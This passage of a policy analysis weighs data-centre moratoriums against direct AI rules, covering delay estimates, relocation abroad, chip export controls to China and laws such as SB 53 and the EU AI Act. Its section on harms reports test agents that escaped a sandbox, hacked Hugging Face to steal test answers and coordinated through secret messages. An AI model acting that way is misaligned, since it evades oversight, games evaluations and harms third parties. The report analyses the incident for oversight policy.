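|---|---|---|
| One state bans new data centres for a year | 5 to 10 hours | Narayanan, reported by Masley |
| Companies postpone a pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| New models wait 14 days before helping with AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | Lifland |
| New models wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones | Lifland |
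| National construction freeze for a year | Up to about 8 months | Calculation above |
| Companies use at most 15% of compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |
| Compute growth slows from about 2028 | 4 years for month-long tasks | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Research compute stops growing in 2027 | 9 years for automated coding | AI Futures Model |

The entries measure delays to different milestones, so small differences between them mean little. Several entries come from the same forecasting group and share its assumptions about how AI research works. A software-only singularity would shrink the last two delays in particular.

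### Would progress catch up afterwards?

People who worry about temporary limits often argue that progress will rebound when the limits end. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean a situation in which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if the rules allowed it, mainly by using more training compute. It argues that progress can rebound rapidly only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and only if progress can return to roughly the level it would have reached without the restriction.

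A cap on training runs could easily meet both conditions. Developers would keep buying chips for other work, and as soon as the cap ended they could use all of them for one very large run. A ban on data centres would leave developers with much less computing power to redirect to training when it ended, because they would still have to build the data centres and connect them to power.

Full recovery within a year of a pause ending looks unlikely. If compute normally triples each year, it should reach nine times its starting level after two years. A developer held to 1.4 times its starting level by a pause in the first year would have to expand its compute more than sixfold in the second to catch up, despite the long wait for electrical transformers. A partial rebound is quite likely, however, because developers can design sites, order equipment and arrange power during the pause, then fill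 the new buildings with better chips than they would have bought a year earlier.

Even if a developer caught up on hardware, it would have missed a year of larger experiments. It could run some of them later, but that would delay their discoveries and the experiments that build on them.

Local moratoriums are less likely than a national one to cause a sudden jump, because they expire on different dates. But they may expire too soon to be useful. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause that ends before the period when extra time matters most may add no time to that period, or may even shorten it. A company that spent the pause preparing to expand might go through the most dangerous stage faster. Felipecalerof prefers measures that officials can adjust, such as a compute cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable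 rate. A building ban is hard to adjust because data centres take a long time to build after it is lifted.

### What a delay is worth

Slowing AI helps if it gives researchers time to make AI safer before it becomes dangerous, or legislators time to write rules they would otherwise write too late. A few hours or days is too short for either. New York expects just its study of data centres to take about a year.

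People who want to slow AI disagree about how much time would be enough. Larsen and Dean think the year gained from their cap would most likely not prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use it to set up a more durable regime. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, while Amodei expects that companies and governments can make it very small "with the right choices". If Lifland is right, even a one-year national moratorium would do little for safety unless it led to something longer. On Amodei's view, a few months could matter a good deal if companies used them to finish particular safeguards.

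How people use the time gained by slowing AI may matter more than how much time they gain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. In one version of the model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51%. In another version, the same policy cuts the chance from 25% to 14%. Slowing capability research as well lowers the chance by no more than one further percentage point in either version. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show how giving safety researchers more compute can improve safety without much delay.

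A data-centre limit doesn't give safety researchers any more computing power. If a company cuts safety experiments by the same proportion as its other experiments, its safety research slows down too. The months gained by slowing AI then mainly help people whose work needs little compute, such as legislators, regulators and theorists. That could still be valuable, particularly if events change what is politically possible. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and that developers' reliance on compute would then give governments considerable leverage.

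Officials who limit construction have little control over when the delay comes. A cap on research compute slows a company immediately, and *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) counts this as one of the cap's main advantages. By contrast, a construction moratorium that starts in late 2026 mostly removes compute that would have become available in 2028. By then AI may already be doing much of the research, so losing those chips could slow developers more than it would today. But if the moratorium expires after six months and developers build the same sites by 2029, they lose the chips for only about a year.

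## What happens if other countries keep building?

A national freeze would slow AI less than the earlier estimates suggest if American companies could build the data centres abroad instead. Foreign developers would also keep building during the freeze, and many opponents of data-centre limits expect China to use that time to catch up.

### Who has the compute now

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the European Union's share below 5%. All the known major AI data centres in Europe together seem to hold less compute than one Amazon campus in Indiana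 that Anthropic uses. China's share is harder to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because outsiders can verify so few of them.

Several other countries have announced sites of a gigawatt or more, which Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists.

| Country | Announced sites (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 5 | 5 |
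| India | 3, 1 and 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 2.4 and 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5, 1 and 1 | 3.5 |
| Brazil | 1.5 and 1 | 2.5 |

The total is 23.6 GW, slightly more than the 21 GW that the same forecast expects Europe to have by 2031. Foreign announcements are probably no more reliable than American ones. Bernstein considers about a third of the capacity announced in North America credible. If the same share of this capacity opened, it would add about 8 GW, which American builders add in about six months.

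The UAE has started building a 5 GW campus, which it unveiled with the United States in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The first 200 MW is due to open in 2026. The European Union has promised up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, but nobody had begun building one by June 2026. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running about as many chips as one gigafactory would have in December 2025.

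China's data centres are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of computer power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which should grow to 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. A site under construction for OpenAI should hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Huawei's chips also provide less computing capacity per megawatt of computer power, with about 480 H100-equivalents at Horinger compared with about 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 chips. Comparing countries by gigawatts therefore overstates China's computing capacity.

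### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out why companies choose to build data centres in one country over another. It estimates the value of a hypothetical 100 MW data centre full of GB200 chips in each of ten countries.

For each country, the model estimates what a large technology company would pay to build the site, equip it, run it and cover its taxes. The company earns $10 an hour from each chip at first, for 70% of the time, and the price falls as better chips come out. It replaces the chips every four years and runs the site for twelve. Because money earned later is worth less, the model discounts every year's cash flow by about 6% a year:

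life-cycle value = sum over years t of [(revenue − costs − taxes) ÷ 1.06^t] + discounted value of the site after 12 years of operation

The last term starts from eight times the site's average yearly operating earnings. The calculation averages the results for a site that waits for a grid connection and one that burns gas until the connection arrives.

An American site has an estimated value of roughly $10 billion. The table gives Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates of how much various changes would reduce that value.

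| Change | Loss in value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 |
| Opening a year late | 543 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| Opening six months late | 353 |
| Typical state tax breaks end | 338 |
| Opening three months late | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | 172 |

Most of the $543 million comes from discounting. Postponing a $10 billion project by a year at a 6% discount rate loses a company about $570 million in present value. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, and it seems to leave out what an AI developer might lose if a competitor trained a better model in the meantime.

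By these figures, ending a state's tax breaks, as New York's governor proposes, costs a developer about as much as a six-month delay. A developer refused permission in one county loses less than 2% of the site's value if it can open in another three months later than planned.

### Would a US limit send projects abroad?

Getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They valued a site in the UAE at 3.5% more than an American one, before accounting for the war with Iran. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A one-year national moratorium could therefore make building abroad more attractive than waiting.

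But these timelines leave out early planning and land permits, the stage when most local limits apply. A developer that has already chosen an American site and then moves abroad has to repeat that stage in a country it may not know. The model also assumes that a site earns the same revenue everywhere. The UAE had the higher value even without an American moratorium, yet companies still put most of their chips in the United States, so a difference of a few per cent doesn't seem to decide where they build.

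GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, written before the UAE had any site of 100 MW, found that total costs there and in the United States were similar. Energy was cheaper in the United States, but construction cost more and permits took longer. The paper suggests American companies may be interested in the UAE partly as a hedge against delays at home. If so, moratoriums would give them more reason to sign contracts there, even if no particular project moved because of a moratorium.

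War has made that hedge much riskier. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE will probably spread its campus across the country and may put parts of it underground. G42, the Emirati company in charge of the project, says work is going as planned.

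Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war would leave a site in the UAE worth 1.7% less than an American one. In their long-war scenario, which assumes a one-year delay, more expensive construction and annual insurance at 1% of the capital cost, the UAE site would be worth 7.8% less. A company would then lose less by waiting out a one-year American moratorium (about 5.5%) than by building in the UAE.

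The Gulf also has too little electricity to replace the United States. BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW for American data centres in 2030 equals about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year if they run constantly. The Gulf states together generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023. At full size, the UAE campus alone could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current power demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

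Privacy and data laws affect inference more than training. Many countries require companies to process some data locally, so companies will build some sites in Europe and Asia whatever the United States does. Those laws don't stop a company from training its next model in another country, though copyright law could make that harder in some places.

### American control over chip exports

The US government can limit relocation in a way that a state or county can't, by refusing to let companies export chips. To get Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. Tighter export rules took effect on 19 November, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes limits on sales to third-party data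 centres in countries under arms embargoes, and a licence requirement for five more countries.

Congress could pair a moratorium with export limits, a combination that Masley thinks could be good policy. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez has an export clause. Export limits would work best at stopping companies from moving to countries that depend on American licences. Stopping them from building in Canada or Finland would probably take new rules and could damage relations with allies. When a single state pauses construction, as New York did, the federal government may not want to stop the capacity from going abroad.

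### The competition with China

Industry-friendly groups responded to New York's pause by warning about foreign competition. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), said AI infrastructure "will be built somewhere" and that a country without enough of it would fall behind. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026) that the pause is a setback in the competition with China. He compares it with European regulation, which he blames for Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

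In Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), former senators Saxby Chambliss, a Republican, and Kent Conrad, a Democrat, call outright bans an "existential threat" to American competitiveness and national security. They point out that China's new five-year plan targets an AI industry worth $1.4 trillion, and that China aims to double its data-centre capacity by 2030.

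These arguments claim both that projects will move and that China will gain. But if an American company builds in Finland instead of Ohio, Ohio loses jobs and tax revenue, while China gains no compute. China pulls ahead only if total American capacity grows much more slowly and Chinese developers can get enough chips to take advantage.

China's main constraint in AI computing is its supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can make. Building more data centres in China would therefore add little AI compute without more chips to fill them.

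For example, suppose a complete freeze limited the growth of American compute to 40% a year, which owners can achieve by installing better chips, while China doubled its compute every year. If the United States started with 72% of the world's total and China with 10%, China would take about five and a half years to catch up.

This answers the claim that a short moratorium would give China the lead, but some risk remains. If American data centres couldn't take all of Nvidia's chips, it would want other customers and have more reason to lobby for sales to China, so export controls would matter more. A smaller American lead could also make AI less safe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a close race pressures democracies to cut corners, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. They want democracies to stay ahead rather than the whole industry to build faster.

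### What chip controls have done to Chinese developers

The best evidence on restricting a whole country's compute comes from American controls on exports to China. These controls cover advanced chips and the machines and memory needed to make them.

The controls have kept Chinese chips well behind. Without the most advanced manufacturing machines, Huawei's supplier can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC can. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Memory is even scarcer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026, and estimates that with only Chinese memory its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

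Smugglers have reduced the effect considerably. Epoch AI estimates that they brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million H100 equivalents, little more than OpenAI alone was using. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, a gap that November's rule addresses, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

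Chinese developers have kept building AI with the chips available to them. They prefer Western chips when they can get them, but can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to be used for training, while open-weight models that need less compute are gaining users. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The chip shortage may be one reason, but the Chinese companies also sell to different customers.

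The controls have been hard to keep in place. An official pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter before it stopped shipping them (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At an illustrative guess of $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 chips, which would provide about as much compute as the whole Horinger site. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

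This suggests that a severe national shortage of compute can hold an AI industry back for years without stopping it. But China's shortage is only roughly comparable to American data-centre limits. China has plenty of electricity and can partly make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. American companies under a construction freeze would be short of power, and could partly make up for that by installing better chips. Chinese developers can also distil stronger American models, while the leading American companies have no stronger models to distil.

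### Inspection and law after a move

A government can inspect a data centre on its own territory, tax it and negotiate with an owner who has already spent billions there. The US federal government keeps these powers if a project moves from New York to Texas, but they pass to the UAE if it moves to Abu Dhabi. American officials then need an agreement or a condition in an export licence to inspect it.

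The law that applies to a model depends less on where the chips are. An American developer is still subject to American law when it trains abroad, and the European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer a model in the EU, wherever they trained it. A finished model is a set of files, so a company can train it in one country and run it for customers in another. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the country where a model was trained doesn't automatically control it, but they expect countries with a lot of compute to have more say over safety tests and permitted uses.

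If data centres moved to other countries, the United States would lose little oversight of AI at present, because New York's study and the Texas audit cover power, water and ownership rather than models. It would lose more if Congress later wanted inspectors to check how companies use their chips and many of those chips were abroad.

Export agreements can preserve some access, but they mostly concern security and ties to China. Researchers for CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* toured a G42 data centre and found no evidence against the company's claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards. They left open whether those standards would be enough against other governments' spies as AI becomes more capable.

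If developers moved projects to the Gulf, they would also no longer face the residents who now object to them. Gulf governments can override local opposition, so the bargaining power that some American campaigners hope to gain from a moratorium wouldn't extend to data centres built there.

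## Which AI harms do the limits leave untouched?

A capacity limit can prevent an AI harm only if the harm depends on computing power that the limit removes. Discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes and harm to children from chatbots need very little computing power. Job loss, large-scale attacks and loss of control over AI systems depend more on future computing power, but existing models can contribute to all three.

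### Harms that need few chips

An employer can screen job applicants with AI using very little compute. If each answer takes about 10^14 FLOP, an H100 running at a tenth of its top speed can produce one answer a second, or 86,400 a day. At $9.52 an hour, the price of a newer chip in late November, screening would cost about a quarter of a cent per applicant. The employer would barely notice if a shortage doubled that price. Whether the system discriminates depends on the data behind it and on whether anyone checks its decisions.

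Some of the software that people object to predates today's chatbots. Jersey City, Philadelphia, Minneapolis and San Francisco have banned landlords from using algorithms to fix rents, according to AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026). The institute also wants local governments to ban biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition, because errors can lead to wrongful arrests. Matching one face against a police database takes very little computing power. Analysing live video from thousands of cameras takes more. A severe national shortage of computing power might therefore make mass surveillance more expensive, but one town's moratorium on data centres wouldn't.

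Fraudsters can make deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people) by running downloaded models on a gaming computer, which limits on data centres do not cover.

The harm chatbots do to children depends on design, such as whether the chatbot encourages a child to keep talking for hours and how it responds to talk of suicide. These chatbots mostly run in data centres, so limits on capacity could still affect them. A company short of computing power might restrict free accounts, which would reduce children's use a little. It might also move free users to a smaller, cheaper model, which could be less safe.

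### Harms that grow with computing power

Limits could slow job loss by making AI more expensive, but only for tasks where AI is barely cheaper than a worker. Suppose a task costs $40 in wages and $2 with AI. Even if a shortage tripled the price of AI, the employer would still save $34. Limits could also give workers more time by delaying models that can take over more jobs. By the earlier estimates, the delay would be a few hours for a one-year ban in one state and up to about eight months for a national freeze.

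The case for limits is stronger for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, because the most dangerous abilities usually appear first in frontier models, which limits could delay. But existing models can cause some of this harm, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents ran on two models, one of them unreleased, in a closed environment with no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local (2026) reports that the agents left each other secret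 messages on a message board, that about 1,200 agents found the board, and that 700 joined the attack.

The capacity limits adopted so far could not have prevented this, because OpenAI already had the models and the chips. Even a steep cut would have left it enough computing power for a test of this size. A limit could still delay a more capable model, which might do more damage if it escaped.

A person who wants help making a biological weapon also needs relatively few answers, so the danger depends much more on what information the model contains and whether it refuses to help than on how many chips its developer has.

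### What a freeze on building doesn't reach

An AI system's abilities come from a stack of layers, and computing power matters much more to some layers than to others:

1. Pretraining gives a model general knowledge.
2. Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant and teaches it to reason and to refuse dangerous requests.
3. Extra inference lets the finished model work longer on a task.
4. Software around the model lets it run programs, search the web and edit files.
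5. Instructions and background documents tell it how to do a particular job.
6. Outside services, such as databases, become easier for AI systems to use.

A freeze on building data centres slows growth in the first three layers but has much less effect on the last three, which people can improve by writing text and ordinary code. Testing these improvements takes some inference, but far less compute than training a new frontier model.

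A developer can repeat post-training on the chips it already has, without a new building, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, including to weaken its refusals. Many such models fit on a server with eight H100s, which draws about 11 kW. Brookings explains that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill covers new AI data centres above 20 MW. That is enough power for about 1,800 of these servers. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because so many models are already free to download.

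Software can also make an existing model more reliable by checking its work. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and a program can reliably recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once 75% of the time with two attempts and 94% with four. Real gains are smaller, because a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason. Extra attempts also use more inference compute, so a shortage makes this method more expensive.

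The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that the upper layers matter. Hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board without anyone having to train another model. But one of the two models was new and more powerful than anything OpenAI had released, so it is hard to separate the effect of coordination from that of training. Better software may also produce its largest gains early, while a strict and lasting freeze would stop the growth in training runs that drives about half of progress in the AI Futures Model.

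The stack argument is therefore most convincing for harms that existing models can cause. It is weaker for harms that require abilities no model has yet, because better instructions and tools may not be enough to produce those abilities.

### What direct rules require now

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they comply. The framework covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and, as Sidley explains, send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties.

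The law lets each company decide what its framework contains. It "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California State Assembly analysis, and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage these risks. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to collect evidence for later rules while giving officials some power to check what companies tell them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

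New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It covers models above a training-compute threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and register with the state. The state opened a registration website on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state office can write more detailed rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce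 the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, took effect in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce them from August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the duties. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm from sources including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

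The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by early December the office was preparing cases against the two companies over agents that had escaped from tests.

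The AI Act also regulates how companies use AI. Since 2 August, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and those who publish deepfakes have had to label them. The Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Since 2 December, it has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The EU has postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2026 to December 2027.

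US states have begun to regulate particular uses of AI. California's governor signed several chatbot bills in 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The legislature also passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September. It would stop employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to corroborate the result, and the worker could ask what data the employer had used.

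| Harm | Mainly depends on | Effect of a capacity limit | Direct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | How employers use AI, and how capable and cheap it gets | Slight delay | None of these laws limits job losses; SB 947 covers only how employers decide on dismissals |
| Discrimination in automated decisions | Use | None | SB 947 for dismissals; EU high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| Harm to children from chatbots | Design of existing chatbots | Almost none | EU disclosure duty and ban on exploiting vulnerabilities; state chatbot laws |
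| Deepfakes and fraud | Existing models, many of them open-weight | None | EU labels; EU ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent |
| Surveillance | Use | Almost none | EU bans on certain practices; local bans on biometric technology |
| Help with cyber or biological attacks | Existing models, with greater danger from future ones | Delays future models | SB 53, RAISE Act from January 2027, EU duties for advanced models |
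| Loss of control | Existing models, with greater danger from future ones | Delays future models | The same three laws |

For the last two harms, the delay could be anything from minutes to months, depending on the limit.

### Duties that a building limit can't supply

Officials cannot tell from a cap on megawatts whether a model would help someone make a weapon; someone has to test the model. The AI Office can demand access for such tests, while SB 53 relies mostly on companies' own assessments.

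Disclosure and incident reports also give governments information they couldn't get by inspecting a building. The Texas audit will show how much water a data centre uses, but inspecting every OpenAI site in June would not have revealed that agents were leaving each other messages. Arnold and Llerena want governments to see more of what companies do with unreleased models, because developers will often use their most capable systems internally first, with fewer safeguards.

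Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made frontier AI developers liable for catastrophic harm and required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to Lawfare. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the later SB 53 left these requirements out. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, allowed only the attorney general to sue, according to Mondaq, so it gave victims no new right to compensation.

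People harmed by an automated decision need a remedy, such as having the decision changed. The AI Now Institute wants local governments that use AI to tell people in advance, let them opt out, explain the decision afterwards and allow an appeal to a human reviewer. Local governments can do much of this without regulating the AI industry, because they decide which systems their own agencies buy. A council worried about both AI and data centres could adopt these rules alongside a moratorium.

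### The local harms that limits do address

For people who live near a proposed data centre, a capacity limit directly regulates the building that would cause the noise, use the water and pollute the air. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover these harms.

A local limit can address noise more completely than any other harm, because noise fades with distance. If the developer builds 20 miles away instead, the original neighbours won't hear the data centre.

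At xAI's site in Memphis, residents who already faced a disproportionately high risk of cancer feared that the company's gas turbines would make the air worse. A community group began monitoring pollution itself, and the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued, according to Brookings. Refusing an air permit would stop turbines before they ran, whereas a lawsuit often comes after people have breathed the fumes. But air pollution travels, and xAI's move across the state line suggests that a local refusal may not protect people who live near a border.

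Limits can also lead to lasting rules. The utility AEP Ohio refused to connect new data centres until July 2025, when it replaced the moratorium with separate rates for them. In Tucson, Arizona, protests over an Amazon project led the city to adopt rules for large water users, though the AI Now Institute says the developer continued with the project after the council rejected it. A town's moratorium is less effective at limiting electricity bills, which may still rise if the data centre opens elsewhere in the same utility's service area.

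Brookings finds that estimates of the environmental effects vary greatly because companies don't share their data. Local officials may know more but be unable to tell residents. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed a non-disclosure agreement, according to the AI Now Institute. A moratorium gives officials time and some leverage to get the figures, and they could also review tax breaks. The few states that have calculated their returns lose 52 to 70 cents of every dollar they spend on sales-tax exemptions for data centres.

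However, most limits don't apply to existing data centres, so people who live beside one need rules on how it operates, such as noise limits and pollution controls.

### Where the direct rules are weak

The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of SB 53, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it. A California official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena show that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A government might therefore not learn of a dangerous failure until it had injured someone, unless the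 company chose to disclose it. When the law does require a report, the report need contain little more than a date and a short summary.

OpenAI disclosed the attack and later let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. But it limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, so California couldn't use that law to demand a wider one. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Around 1 December, the attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill that would go further and set "speed limits" for AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

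It is also hard to tell whether companies obey SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own framework required. Employees might be the best source of evidence, but late amendments narrowed the law's protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The public can't obtain incident reports through New York's public-records law, because the RAISE Act exempts them.

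The EU has stronger powers but few people to use them. Its AI Office has 145 staff, about 35 of whom work on enforcement (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers the summer's escapes (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The labelling rules exempt people who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons, and fraudsters are unlikely to follow them. Researchers also told Soares that AI-generated messages can persuade people who know a machine wrote them.

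American fines are tiny for a company the size of Anthropic. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act equals about 13 minutes of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100 MW data centre three months late costs about $178 million, so a county council can cost an AI company far more than New York's attorney general can under the Act. But the delay costs a careful developer as much as a reckless one, so it gives neither a reason to make its models safer.

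## How do the limits compare with controls designed around computing power?

Researchers proposed regulating AI through its hardware before most of the local moratoriums existed. Their proposals also regulate AI by proxy, but through chips, training runs and cloud customers instead of land and electricity. The European Union and California have made some of these proposals law.

### Why researchers chose compute

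*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controls designed around computing power. The paper, which has 19 authors, some of them then at OpenAI, credits T. Hwang with drawing attention to the idea in 2018. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build AI, and computing power is the easiest of the three to control. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, but a chip can do only one user's work at a time, and its owner can cut that user off.

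Compute controls can also apply before a model exists. A finished model runs on relatively little hardware, so officials would struggle to find every copy after a leak or theft. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which are much easier to detect. Sastry and colleagues therefore think that rules on how people use AI can't prevent the most severe harms without rules on how companies develop it.

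Their argument relies on four properties of compute. A local building limit makes full use of only one.

| Property | What it lets a government do | Use in a local building limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Find large AI sites by their size, power and cooling | Full: a large site needs permits and usually a grid connection |
| Excludability | Keep a particular user away from chips | Partial: a town can keep chips off its land, but can't stop a company using chips elsewhere |
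| Quantifiability | Count chips and operations | Rough: many caps count megawatts, and each megawatt yields more computation every year |
| Concentrated supply | Act through a handful of suppliers | None: a great many places have land and power |

The concentrated supply of advanced chips matters most when developers could relocate to avoid a rule. A developer that one county turns away can try another, but it will still depend on the same chip suppliers. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those chips. A rule on either company would affect every frontier developer in the world, which is why the United States can use export controls against China.

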